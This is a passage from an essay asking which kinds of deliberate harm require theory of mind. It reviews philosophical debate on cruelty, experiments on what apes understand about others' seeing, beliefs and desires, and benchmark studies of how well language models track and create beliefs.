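Kristin Andrews's *Ape Autonomy?* (2013) replies that this requirement is too strict. Children do not begin to understand belief until they are about four, yet people treat them as agents well before that. Adults, too, seldom consider their reasons when they make moral judgements. Her companion paper, *Great Ape Mindreading* (2013), adds that people cannot evaluate their own reasons until adolescence. She suggests that an agent need only be able to tell intentional acts from unintentional ones and to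 work at changing its own behaviour.

An agent that means to hurt someone also has to predict what its actions will do. According to Andrews, people mostly do this without thinking about beliefs and desires. They rely on someone's personality, past behaviour and emotional state, on stereotypes, and on what they would do themselves. The worker backstage could expect his colleague to panic because she panicked last time. Andrews thinks people turn to beliefs mainly when someone behaves oddly and they want to know why. Her example is an early human who puts hard-won meat into a fire. His neighbours could have shunned him as mad, but if they wondered why he did it, they could have learned to cook.

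If she is right, an agent without a theory of mind could hurt others in familiar ways but would struggle to invent new ones. Nell mentions burglars in fourteenth-century England who held a housewife over a fire until she told them where her goods were. A gang that had seen this work could repeat the steps, but whoever first thought of it probably had to realise that the housewife would rather lose her goods than bear the pain.

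Andrews shows that agents can do without attributing beliefs, but not that they can do without attributing any mental states. By "theory of mind" she means understanding that people act on beliefs and desires. In the broad sense, the term also covers attributing an intention, which is involved in telling an intentional act from an accident, and attributing an emotion, which is involved in judging someone's emotional state.

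She also says that she has only removed an objection to apes' being moral agents and has not shown that they are. Simoneau-Gilbert (2025), in *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?*, argues that moral agency comes in degrees and is separate from moral responsibility. Deliberate harm probably requires less than either.

### The dispute over Nell's definition

If cruelty means inflicting pain because the victim will suffer, Nell was right that it requires some theory of mind. Several commentators thought he had defined cruelty badly.

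Nick Zangwill found Nell's definition too broad. A surgeon may deliberately cause pain, and may even be pleased about it if it means the treatment is working. Nell had excluded pain that is a by-product of healing, but Zangwill objected that he kept using the same definition. The exclusion also doesn't cover a dentist who prods a tooth to find out where it hurts, because the dentist needs the patient to feel pain.

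The physiologist Mary Dallman found the definition too narrow because she thought unprovoked attacks within animal groups were analogous to human cruelty. Baboons that have lost to a dominant male have lower levels of a stress hormone if they then attack a weaker animal. This suggests that attacking relieves stress, but the relief may come from fighting rather than from the victim's suffering. Ralf-Peter Behrendt cited young macaques, which soon learn to look away from a hostile stare and later learn their rank in the troop. He took this as evidence against Nell's claim that intending pain requires a theory of mind, but the macaques' behavior shows only that they can read a threat, not that they intend to cause pain. Pierre van den Berghe thought it rash to rule out cruelty in orcas, given how many claims of human uniqueness have failed.

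None of this convinced Nell. Mayes's *Naturalizing Cruelty* quotes his reply about chimpanzees that kill their neighbours as well as other animals. Nell wrote that the question was whether they could intend to inflict pain, and do so because it would make the victim suffer. This wording also excludes the dentist, who wants to find the bad tooth and would gladly do so painlessly.

Harold Herzog and Arnold Arluke also objected that a definition that depends on intent plays down serious harm by people who have no clear wish to cause it, such as animal hoarders. Such harm is common. Andrew Rowan cited a study of 1,863 cruelty cases in South Africa, more than 80% of which involved neglect. According to Mayes, Nell's general answer to his critics was that the definition suited his purposes. That seems fair for deliberate harm, because hoarders aren't trying to make their animals suffer and may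 not notice that they do.

The philosopher Mayes wanted to drop the requirement altogether. He imagined two brothers, Cyrus and Seth, who love hurting people. Cyrus's pleasure depends on knowing that his victims suffer. Seth enjoys himself most when he doesn't think about their suffering, and feels bad if his mother makes him think about it. Mayes expected most readers to call both brothers cruel. He proposed defining cruelty as a disposition to be "rewarded by the perception of injury". Small children and cats could have this disposition, and he thought robots might one day have it too. He would then distinguish biological cruelty, which needs no intention, from psychological cruelty, which does, similar to a distinction biologists already make for altruism.

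This may well be a better definition for studying how cruelty evolved, but it is less useful for deciding who harms deliberately, because it includes people who only watch. Enjoying the sight of an injury is different from trying to cause one. Seth also has a theory of mind, which is why his mother can spoil his fun, so he isn't an example of cruelty without one.

### Which harms need which attributions

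The question is difficult partly because "theory of mind" covers so much, and *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) reports complaints that the concept has become too broad. An agent might be able to attribute some mental states but not others, and different harms require attributing different states. In the table, "emotion" includes pain.

| Harm | What the agent must attribute to others | What a behaviour reader could still do |
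|---|---|---|
| Injury or killing | Nothing | Break a leg |
| Theft | Nothing, if it simply grabs the object; perception or knowledge, if it plans around what the owner can see or knows; desire, if it wants the owner to miss the object | Take food whenever the owner's back is turned |
| Deception | Belief | Repeat a call that has sent others running before |
| Humiliation | Emotion, and beliefs about what other people think | Repeat a taunt that made someone blush |
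| Cruelty | Emotion | Hit someone to hear a scream |

Deception requires belief because, as *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) puts it, a deceiver intends to cause a false belief. An animal that gives a false alarm and then eats the food the others leave behind may have learned only that the call clears the area. If so, it misleads them without trying to make them believe anything.

Humiliation probably requires the most theory of mind. To plan it, the agent has to expect that the victim will believe others now think less of him and will feel ashamed as a result, so the agent has to represent a belief about other people's beliefs. The backstage remark requires nearly as much.

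Cruelty requires less understanding of other minds than lying does. Someone who wants another person to suffer must understand that the other can feel pain, but need not know what he believes. The child psychiatrist Sebastian Kraemer wrote that toddlers readily hurt siblings, friends and pets, sometimes to see how much the victim can stand. Mayes thought it uncharitable to read such remarks as claiming that small children have advanced mental abilities. A child may well understand that his sister is upset long before he can pass a false-belief test, such as predicting that Maxi will look for his chocolate where he left it, not where it was moved while he was away. Such a test is therefore a reasonable check on whether a child, an ape or a language model could set out to deceive someone, but a poor check on whether it could be cruel.

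## What apes understand about other minds

In the early 1970s, the psychologist Emil Menzel studied a group of young chimpanzees in a one-acre enclosure. He showed one chimpanzee where he had hidden some food, returned it to the others and then released the whole group. When he chose a female called Belle, she usually led the others to the food, but a stronger male called Rock began taking all of it. Belle responded by sitting on the food until he left. Rock learned to push her aside and search under her, so she started stopping short of the hiding place and waiting for him to look elsewhere. Menzel reported in 1974 that a few times she led the group in the wrong direction and doubled back while Rock was searching.

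Belle may have wanted Rock to believe that the food was somewhere else, or she may have learned by trial and error that he searched wherever she went, which would be behaviour reading. Menzel's observations fit both explanations, and researchers have been trying to distinguish between them ever since.

### The demand for a false-belief test

Premack and Woodruff showed their chimpanzee, Sarah, films of a person struggling with a problem, such as bananas that were out of reach. She then chose between photographs, one of which showed a solution. She usually chose the solution, and they concluded that she understood what the person was trying to do. But she could instead have been picking the photograph that showed what she would have done herself.

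The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024) describes a problem with testing whether apes understand other minds, which the philosophers Daniel Dennett, Jonathan Bennett and Gilbert Harman each noticed. If an ape and a person know the same facts and want the same thing, the ape can predict the person's behaviour from its own view of the situation. A good test therefore needs a case where their views differ. Belief is useful for this because, unlike knowledge, it can be false.

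Dennett's version works like the test with Maxi's chocolate. A chimpanzee watches someone leave the key to a banana locker in one box, then sees a second person, Sneaky Pete, move the key to another. Apes, unlike children, cannot say where they expect someone to look, and researchers took almost forty years to find a version that apes seemed to pass.

### Begging and competing for food

Meanwhile, researchers asked the simpler question of whether apes understand seeing. In 1996 Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy let chimpanzees beg for food from either of two people, only one of whom could see them. The chimpanzees avoided people whose backs were turned but begged from people with buckets over their heads. Children aged two to five passed the same tests. Povinelli, who had been enthusiastic about the idea that chimpanzees have a theory of mind, became one of its firmest critics.

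Chimpanzees did no better in other experiments from the period. In one described by Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008), two people pointed to where food might be, but only one of them had watched someone hide it. The chimpanzees followed both people's pointing indiscriminately. They also failed a nonverbal false-belief test that five-year-olds passed easily.

Critics replied that wild chimpanzees seldom get food by asking and more often have to compete for it. Brian Hare and colleagues designed an experiment around competition in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (2000). They put a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee on opposite sides of an enclosure. One piece of food lay in the open and the other behind a barrier, where only the subordinate could see it. The subordinates preferred the hidden piece.

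The subordinates might have been avoiding whichever piece of food the dominant was heading for. To test this, the experimenters gave the subordinate a head start in some trials and made it choose before they released the dominant. It still preferred the piece hidden from the dominant. Call (2001) describes a further control with a transparent barrier, which does not block the dominant's view and so should offer the subordinate no protection.

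Chimpanzees also hid from people when competing for food. Call and Tomasello (2008) describe an experiment in which chimpanzees competed with a human in a glass booth and approached the food from the side where an opaque barrier concealed them. They did so from the first trials, so they probably did not learn this during the experiment.

The result with two chimpanzees is less robust than this may suggest. Krachun (2009) cites a 2002 study by Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli as contrary evidence. In *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation*, Braeuer, Call and Tomasello found the preference again, but only in some layouts of the space. They suggest that the layout affects how intense the competition is, and therefore which strategy a subordinate adopts.

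### The logical problem

Even a perfectly reliable result would have left the sceptics unmoved. Their objection, now known as the logical problem, goes like this:

1. An ape cannot observe that a rival sees the food. It has to infer this from something visible, such as the direction of the rival's head and the absence of a barrier.
2. Those visible facts already predict what the rival will do, because rivals tend to go for food that they are facing with nothing in the way.
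3. An ape could therefore learn or inherit a rule that links the visible facts directly to the rival's behaviour, without any idea of seeing.
4. An ape with the rule and an ape with the idea would make the same choices, so a correct choice does not show which of them the experimenter has tested.

Adding more controls of the same kind doesn't help, because each new barrier or head position is another visible fact that a rule could cover.

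One reply is that this explanation needs too many rules. By one count, Povinelli and his colleague Derek Penn needed at least nine to explain the results available in 2007, whereas a single concept of seeing would explain them all. The philosopher Cameron Buckner also points out that people have to infer what others see from visible cues too, so if relying on cues ruled out a theory of mind, nobody would have one. His objection to the standard of proof is fair, but it doesn't show that apes would meet a better standard. A similar dispute has since arisen over language models.

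### The goggles test

In 1998 the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed an experiment to get round the problem. A chimpanzee tries on two pairs of goggles that look alike from outside except for the colour of the rims. It can see through one pair but not the other. It can then beg from either of two people, each wearing one of the pairs. Since it has never watched anyone else wear the goggles, it can't have learned how people behave in each pair. It can choose correctly only by applying its own experience to somebody else.

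Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk tried a version with buckets and visors, and their chimpanzees failed. Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015) tried two more in *The goggles experiment*. In the first, an experimenter held a mask in front of each of 25 chimpanzees to let the animal learn whether it could see through the mask. She then held the mask to her own face and turned to one side. The chimpanzees looked in the same direction as she did in about 60% of trials, whether or not the mask was see-through. Infants of 18 months had passed a similar test with blindfolds.

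In the second version, 18 chimpanzees could steal food from either of two boxes while the experimenter sat opposite. If she saw a hand in a box, she pulled the food away. One box had an opaque lid, and the other had a lid made of screen, which the chimpanzees could see through when it was open. Once she closed the lids, both looked opaque from the chimpanzees' side, but she could still see through the screen. The chimpanzees chose the opaque box 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They had no such preference between an opaque and a transparent lid when she was out of the room, and they did not improve over the trials, so they probably weren't learning from their mistakes.

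The effect is small but statistically significant. Only six of the 18 chose the opaque box more than half the time in both this test and an easier one with a transparent lid. As a group, they did no better on the easier test, which is puzzling if the screen required an extra step of reasoning.

Ravens have produced a similar result. They hide food and steal from one another, so they have reason to care who is watching. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, taught nine ravens to spy through a peephole on a person hiding cheese in the next room. Each raven then hid its own food while a loudspeaker in the next room played the sounds of another raven. When the peephole was open, the ravens finished hiding the food sooner and went back less often to improve the hiding place, just as they did when another raven could watch through a window.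 No other raven was there, so they could not have been responding to its gaze. However, as a group they did not avoid the part of the room that was visible through the peephole. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* indicates by its title that dogs, by contrast, failed a test of this kind.

Some sceptics doubt that even a clear success would settle the matter. A chimpanzee might understand its own seeing only as having a clear line between itself and an object. If so, it learns only that the screen leaves the line clear, and applies only that to the experimenter. The psychologist Gergely Csibra argues that an animal has a concept of seeing only if it understands that seeing gives another individual a representation of the world, not merely a tendency to act. Kristin Andrews objected instead that a chimpanzee might learn only what one can and can't do while wearing the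 goggles.

These objections are hard to answer, but they matter less for the question of harm than for the theory of concepts. A chimpanzee that can work out whether a rival can see some food, even through an unfamiliar material, can use that knowledge to plan a theft. Chimpanzees probably understand this much about perception. Researchers have not settled whether they also understand that seeing is an experience.

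### False belief

Apes finally seemed to pass a false-belief test when researchers tracked their eye movements. In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016), Krupenye, Kano and colleagues showed videos to chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. In the first experiment, someone in an ape costume, called King Kong, hits a man and hides in one of two haystacks. The man leaves to fetch a stick, and while he is away, King Kong leaves too. The man comes back and walks towards a point between the haystacks. The researchers recorded which haystack the apes looked at first.

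King Kong also switched haystacks before leaving. Some apes saw a version in which the man watched the switch and should therefore expect to find King Kong in the second haystack. Others saw a version in which the man missed the switch and should expect to find him in the first. An ape that always looked at the first hiding place, or always at the last, would be right in only one version.

Of the 30 apes that looked at either haystack, 20 looked first at the one where the man wrongly thought King Kong was. This result could be chance (p = 0.098). In a second experiment, King Kong stole a stone and hid it in one of two boxes, and 17 of 22 apes looked first at the box where the man should expect it (p = 0.016). The preference was clear when the researchers pooled the results of the 29 apes that took part in both experiments.

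Krupenye and colleagues conceded that a simple rule, that people search for things where they last saw them, could still explain this. So Kano, Krupenye and colleagues combined the video with the goggles test in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019). They let 47 apes examine a white cloth barrier up close. About half the apes got a barrier they could see through, and the rest got an opaque one that looked the same from a distance. Every ape then watched the same video, in which the man hides behind such a barrier while King Kong moves the object and takes it away. Only apes that had examined the opaque barrier should expect him to search in the old place.

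The apes' first looks did not differ significantly between the groups. Among the apes that looked at either box, seven of 13 in the opaque group looked first at the old place, compared with six of 17 in the other group. Another 17 apes looked at neither box. The groups differed in how long they looked at each box over six seconds, and the opaque group favoured the old place (p = 0.033). The researchers had reason to use both measures, since looking time had given steadier results in studies of people, but a difference on only one of the two is modest support.

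Another problem is that the infant studies on which the researchers modelled these experiments have replicated only in part. In the closest model, a 2007 study, two-year-olds looked towards the place where an actor falsely believed an object to be. Kano and colleagues report that later attempts mostly reproduced the version in which the actor sees the object move once before it disappears, but mostly failed to reproduce the version in which it moves only behind the actor's back. In some attempts, people just looked at the last place the object had been.

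Some of the failures were with adults, who certainly understand false beliefs. This casts more doubt on the method than on the people tested, but it also makes a success by apes harder to interpret. In the apes' favour, Kano and colleagues deliberately used the version that had failed more often with people. Their result in the opaque group held among the 11 apes that had not seen that version in the 2016 study.

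Apes may also pass these tests with something simpler than a concept of belief. The philosopher Stephen Butterfill and the psychologist Ian Apperly propose that people and some animals share a minimal system that records where another individual last encountered an object. This is enough to predict that the man will go to the wrong box. The system should fail when someone is mistaken about *what* an object is, for example when a person sees a ball that is red on one side and blue on the other and thinks there are two balls. Testing apes with this kind of mistake would help to separate the two explanations.

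*Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (Buttelmann et al., 2017) found further evidence in apes' actions, not just their eye movements. Together, the studies make it likely that apes can expect someone to act on out-of-date information. They are weaker evidence that apes think of this as a false belief, and none shows apes trying to create one.

### Knowledge and ignorance

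Apes also respond to what a rival has seen earlier. In a variation on the food competition, a subordinate watched an experimenter hide food behind one of two barriers. Sometimes the dominant watched too, and sometimes a closed door blocked its view. Hare (2006) reports that subordinates were more likely to approach the food if the dominant had not seen it being hidden. The barriers hid the food from the dominant during the contest, so the subordinates must have kept some record of what it had seen. This is reasonable evidence that apes keep track of what others know, or of something close to it.

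Subordinate apes' behavior around contested food is weaker evidence that apes understand ignorance. A subordinate may stay away when it represents the dominant as knowing about the food, and otherwise take the food without representing anything about the dominant's mind.

Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, tried to test directly whether bonobos recognise a partner's ignorance. Three male bonobos, Nyota, Kanzi and Teco, watched one experimenter hide food under one of three cups while a second sat behind a barrier. In some trials the barrier had a window through which the second experimenter could see where the food went. After the barrier was removed, he waited ten seconds and wondered aloud where the food was. If he found it, the bonobo got it.

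The three bonobos pointed to the right cup sooner and more often when the man sitting opposite had not seen where the food was hidden. The odds that they would point when he knew where it was were about 0.29 times the odds when he didn't. One of the bonobos, Nyota, also pointed less when nobody was sitting opposite, so he wasn't just reaching for the food. But three is a very small sample, and Catherine Crockford, who studies wild chimpanzees, told Michigan Public (2025) only that at least two of them showed the effect. Crockford's earlier work found that wild chimpanzees gave more warning calls about a snake when group members had not seen it, although excitement might explain some of that.

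Two replies offer simpler explanations. Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, imagine a prisoner in a dungeon who sees a stranger walk past the window, near the key. The prisoner would bang on the glass and point without any view about what the stranger knows. Likewise, a bonobo might point because it has no idea what the experimenter will do. A better test would check whether bonobos have definite expectations about what an ignorant person will do. For example, they might be surprised if he found food on his first try among fifty possible hiding places.

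Tauzin (2025) argues in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes* that rewards are enough to explain the pointing. In the practice trials, the experimenter always saw the food and always handed it over, so the bonobos learned that pointing was unnecessary. The trials with a window were almost the same as practice, but without the window, a bonobo that didn't point could expect to get the food only a third of the time. Townrow and Krupenye found no sign of learning during the test, but the bonobos could have learned beforehand. An earlier, larger study by Tauzin and others found that apes did not adjust their pointing to what a partner knew, while human infants did.

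In *Reply to Royka and Santos* (2025), Townrow and Krupenye accept that their experiment alone cannot rule out the dungeon explanation. They think the evidence about false belief makes their own explanation more plausible, but that evidence also has problems. Bonobos may attribute ignorance to others, but nobody has yet shown that they do.

### Desire

Apes' understanding of what others want has received less attention, although it matters a great deal for harm. Chimpanzees seem to notice what someone is trying to do. In a 2004 experiment by Josep Call and others, they gave up sooner on a person who was unwilling to hand over food than on one who tried and failed.

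It is harder to show that apes understand a desire they do not share. Bugnyar and colleagues describe a turn-taking game in which chimpanzees predicted which food a competitor would prefer, without seeing the competitor look at the options. But the chimpanzees expected the competitor to like what they liked, which raises the same difficulty the philosophers found with Sarah. In *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) attribute preferences to virtual competitors?* (2025), chimpanzees had to choose prey on a screen according to a virtual rival's preferences. They failed in two experiments, perhaps because the stakes were low or the preferences were not obvious enough.

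Apes probably recognise goals in what others do, but the evidence that they can attribute desires they do not share is weak. An ape with only the first ability could snatch food that another was reaching for, but would struggle to spoil something that only the other valued. None of these experiments tests whether apes can attribute pain to others, an ability that cruelty requires.

### Whether competition drove the ability

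Chimpanzees failed when they had to beg from people but did much better when they competed with one another. They also failed with Karg and colleagues' masks but succeeded when stealing from the boxes. This pattern fits what is now called the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, an idea Alison Jolly proposed in 1966 and Nicholas Humphrey in 1976. According to this hypothesis, primates became intelligent largely because they had to outwit rivals and manage alliances. Knowing what its rivals can see helps an animal get more food and avoid being attacked.

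However, the tests are hard to compare directly. Following someone's gaze is quick and fairly automatic, while the chimpanzees could take as long as they liked to choose a box. They could also remember the boxes by position, whereas the masks differed only in colour. Penn and Povinelli add that animals are most likely to have ready-made rules for situations they often face, so success in a natural competition may come more from those rules than from insight.

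The setting in which an ability appears does not show why it evolved. People may do arithmetic more carefully when money is at stake, but that would not show that arithmetic evolved for bargaining. Andrews thinks that theory of mind evolved mainly to explain odd behaviour, and Zawidzki thinks it helped individuals to regulate one another. If the bonobos were informing an ignorant partner, they were using theory of mind to cooperate.

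Apes' better performance in competition suggests that they use what they know about others when they have something to gain. They can do this without wanting to hurt a rival. The subordinates who went for the hidden food were trying to eat without getting into a fight.

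## How well AI systems model beliefs and intentions

Unlike apes, language models can answer in words when asked where someone will look for a hidden object, so researchers first tested them with the kind of false-belief story that psychologists use with children.

### Story tests

For a study published in 2024, Michal Kosinski asked a research assistant who did not know his hypothesis to write forty new false-belief tasks, so that models could not have memorised them. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026).

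In 2023, Tomer Ullman showed that language models' success on tests of reasoning about beliefs could be fragile. In one standard story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes the label because she can't see inside. Ullman changed the story to make the bag transparent. GPT-3.5, the model before GPT-4, passed the original version but often still answered that she believed the label when she could see the popcorn. Ullman concluded that whatever these models contained was "probably not Theory-of-Mind".

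Some of these failures may have come from misjudging what the character could see, rather than from difficulty reasoning about her beliefs. Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2025 study in which Pi and others stated outright that people can see what is in a transparent bag. That removed many of the errors, so the models could often work out the character's belief once they had correctly judged what she could see.

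In 2024 James Strachan and co-authors compared models with people on a wide range of tests. GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and outperformed them on irony and other non-literal speech. Critics replied that the tests were old and had probably been in GPT-4's training data. When another group wrote new questions, GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people.

Melanie Sclar and colleagues then used a program to generate stories and search for the ones that models most often got wrong. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) report in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* that accuracy on these stories fell to 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for one version of Meta's Llama. They add that adults sometimes fail altered stories too, so it is unclear how much models differ from people in this respect.

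Later models do much better on ordinary stories. *CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adapted a set of children's tasks into 591 illustrated stories and counted a story as solved only if the model answered every question about it correctly. Of the 399 stories that make sense without the pictures, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 93% from the text alone, GPT-5.4 solved 87% and people solved 76%. The models received hints after each answer, which may have helped them with later questions.

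These stories also cover desires and intentions. In one, the model has to choose between an apple and chocolate for itself, then predict which one a boy will pick, given that he prefers the other. Every model solved at least 92% of the stories about desires, and most models solved all of them. The evidence that apes can make such predictions is much weaker. The models did worse on the stories about intentions. From the text alone, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 90%, GPT-5.4 76% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 52%, while people solved 67%.

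### Creating a belief

A story test shows whether a model can work out what someone believes after the events in the story. The worker backstage instead knew which belief he wanted his colleague to have and needed to find a way to produce it.

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave language models this kind of problem but did not let them persuade anyone through conversation. For example, a model might have to make Liam believe that a clock is in the cupboard when it is somewhere else. It could send characters in and out of rooms, move objects and change the objects' settings. One solution is to let Liam see the clock in the cupboard, send him out and then move it. In harder tasks, the model had to give Liam a belief about what Ava believed, or achieve two or three such goals at once.

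The researchers set 120 goals in each of five settings, including a hospital and a wedding reception, for a total of 600 tasks. Six models attempted all 600. Forty people, who had first passed two easy tasks, did 15 each by dragging and dropping characters and objects. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to outperform the people.

Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a story with questions about who believed what. The table compares results on the two versions of the 440 tasks that involved a false belief. It leaves out two older Claude models that failed nearly everything.

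| Model | Answered every question correctly | Created the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |

These four models look about equally good on the questions alone, with GPT-5 last. But only GPT-5 could use the same understanding to plan. In 74 cases, it achieved the goal even though it got at least one of the corresponding questions wrong. Slater and colleagues can't explain this, but they suggest that training models to act as agents may make them better at tasks that involve acting.

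GPT-5's success rate varied more across the five settings than people's did, with a standard deviation of about five percentage points compared with about one. The setting, such as a hotel or a hospital, should not affect what Liam believes about the clock, so the model may have relied partly on associations between words. Slater and colleagues accept that it could have used shortcuts. The characters also always went where the model sent them, which real people might not do.

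Creating true beliefs was easier than creating false ones, both for people and for all the models that did at all well. Creating a false belief is harder because the character has to miss something, so the difference does not show any reluctance to deceive, although Slater and colleagues call it a positive sign for AI safety. The difference was also much smaller for GPT-5 than for the other capable models.

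### Playing against an opponent

An opponent may also adapt to what a model does. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared how 2,099 model agents and 251 people played two games against computer opponents. Each agent was a separate run of one of a few models.

In one game the player is an employee who chooses in each round to work or shirk, while the employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer learns from the employee's choices, so a good player has to anticipate what the employer expects. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. The older GPT-4.1 shirked in 95% of rounds and earned an average of 18.5 cents a round. When it had to predict the employer's choice before making its own, it chose to work in almost half the rounds and earned 27.8 cents a round, about as much as people did.

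Sohail and colleagues then asked which of three strategies best explained each player's choices. The first is simple reward learning, in which a player repeats whatever has been rewarded, without considering the employer. In the second, the player tracks how often the employer inspects. In the third, the player also considers how its own choices will change the employer's expectations. The third strategy best matched people and GPT-5, while simple reward learning best matched GPT-4.1 without the extra prompt. The match for GPT-5 was imperfect, since GPT-5 switched between working and shirking in 53% of rounds and a simulated player using the fitted strategy switched in 43%.

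The other game was rock-paper-scissors against three kinds of opponent, which reasoned at different depths. GPT-5 outscored people against all three. It did better as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse. The comparison favoured the models, because they saw a list of the last ten rounds before each choice and had no time limit. People had three seconds to choose and had to rely on memory.

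Sohail and colleagues collected the model data between August and October 2025. GPT-5 was also the strongest model Slater and colleagues tested, and newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have since overtaken it. Both studies therefore probably understate what the best systems can now do.

### What newer models still get wrong

*LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) puts newer models in control of a simulated household robot. In one kind of problem, a resident asks for an apple without knowing someone else had it thrown away, and the robot has to tell her. In another, a resident takes the wrong umbrella because he doesn't know his housemate has bought one just like his.

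GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 83.5% of 750 episodes, and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 82%. But theory of mind ranked fourteenth out of fifteen skills. The best models from six developers passed an average of 66% of the episodes that tested it, with scores ranging from 27% to 87%. The same models passed an average of 87% of the episodes that tested memory for people's preferences and routines, so a model can evidently recall what happened in a house and still lose track of who knows about it.

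Beliefs about beliefs are harder still to model, although older tests tended to hide this. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four watched the cake being moved, and each knew the others were watching, that single event determines all four layers of belief, and the answer is just where the cake is.

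You et al. measure how many layers a question has by counting the different events someone must consider to work out what Amy thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on. By this measure, only 2.5% of the four-layer questions in one existing test really had four layers. They wrote 1,000 new questions in which every layer depends on a different event. GPT-6 Sol correctly answered 92% of the one-layer questions, 62% of the two-layer questions and 32.5% of the four-layer questions.

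Most people can't answer four-layer questions either. In a small pilot study, participants got 6.7% of them right, though they couldn't reread the stories. Few ways of hurting someone would need four layers, and even humiliation needs only about two.

Part of the difficulty seems to lie in searching through the story. You et al. had GPT-6 Sol record only who saw or heard what, then used an ordinary program to work out the answer from that record. On the narrative versions of the four-layer questions, accuracy rose to 76%, from 42% when the model reasoned step by step on its own.

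Other failures come from not accounting for what someone else doesn't know. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, July 2026) describes a test in which two players try to choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. They have to find a Schelling point, a choice that stands out enough for both to settle on it. Suppose one player is a chef, the other is a gardener, and the words are "oven", "spade", "basil" and "time". If each knows the other's job, they should choose "basil", which suits both. If only the chef knows the other's job, both should choose "spade", since the gardener has no reason to think of cooking. If neither knows, the best choice is "time", a common word unrelated to either job.

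Fourteen models played 90 games each. Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated almost perfectly when both players knew each other's jobs and when only one knew the other's. When neither knew, it struggled unless prompted to consider what the other player knew. Most other models made the expected choice only 20% to 30% of the time when only one player knew the other's job. When neither knew, models that made a mistake usually chose a word connected with their own job, much as younger children rely on their own knowledge in the story about Maxi. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have had an advantage because it also wrote the scenarios, so the expected words came from its own associations.

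### The case for shortcuts

*A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) reports that most researchers have reached sceptical conclusions about theory of mind in language models. Natalie Shapira and colleagues compared the models to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around him. On this view, a model responds to the wording and structure of a familiar kind of story, so its answer shows little about whether it can reason about beliefs.

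Matthew Riemer and colleagues argued that the standard tests are broken because they measure whether a model can predict what another agent will do, not whether it adapts its own behaviour accordingly. A model may manage the first without the second. Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Ullman thought that researchers disagreed partly because some ask whether models behave as people do, while others ask whether models produce that behaviour by the same kind of computation.

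Small models provide good evidence for Riemer's distinction. Suppose Mary picks up a packet of crisps without knowing that they are mouldy. A model might correctly say that she doesn't know about the mould, then predict that she will complain about it instead of paying. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B identified a character's mental state 99.4% of the time on one test but predicted the resulting behaviour only 28.9% of the time. Reminding the model to consider the mental state raised the second figure to 63.2%. The model could often connect the mental state to the behaviour, but usually didn't do so without the reminder.

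Slater and colleagues found a similar gap in Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not in GPT-5. The first two models answered questions about beliefs far more reliably than they created beliefs. Riemer's complaint about the tests still applies, because nobody could have identified GPT-5 as the best planner from its answers.

Playing a game well does not prove that a model is tracking its opponent's beliefs. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) used a repeated game of hide-and-seek in which the seeker tries to match the hider's choice and the hider tries to avoid a match. The opponents were programs, so the researchers could check exactly what each one "believed" at every step. When they told GPT-5.4 those beliefs, it made the best choice in 96% of 54 decisions, compared with 67% without them. When it had to infer the beliefs from earlier rounds, its estimates were less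 accurate than if it had answered 50% every time.

GPT-5.4 was therefore much better at using information about an opponent's beliefs than at working out those beliefs itself. This is a reason for caution about Sohail and colleagues' result. GPT-5 may have made the choices that a player tracking the employer's expectations would make, but it could have arrived at them in some other way.

### Beliefs inside the models

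Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity while it processes a story. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Zhu and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the internal activity of two small models. The probe could identify separately what the main character believed and what was actually true. For Maxi's story, this would mean that the model represents both where he thinks the chocolate is and where it actually is. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that probes can also detect beliefs in a model that processes video.

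A probe shows that a model's internal activity contains the information, but the model might not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change that activity and see whether the model's answer changes.

Sahin and colleagues studied a language model using pairs of stories. In one, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and leaves before its owner drives it to Juniper Lane. In the other, she sees it move. The researchers copied the output of individual attention heads, small components that carry information between words, from one story into the other. They found that some heads in the middle of the model signaled whether Alice's belief was out of date. Heads in later layers then retrieved the old street or the new one.

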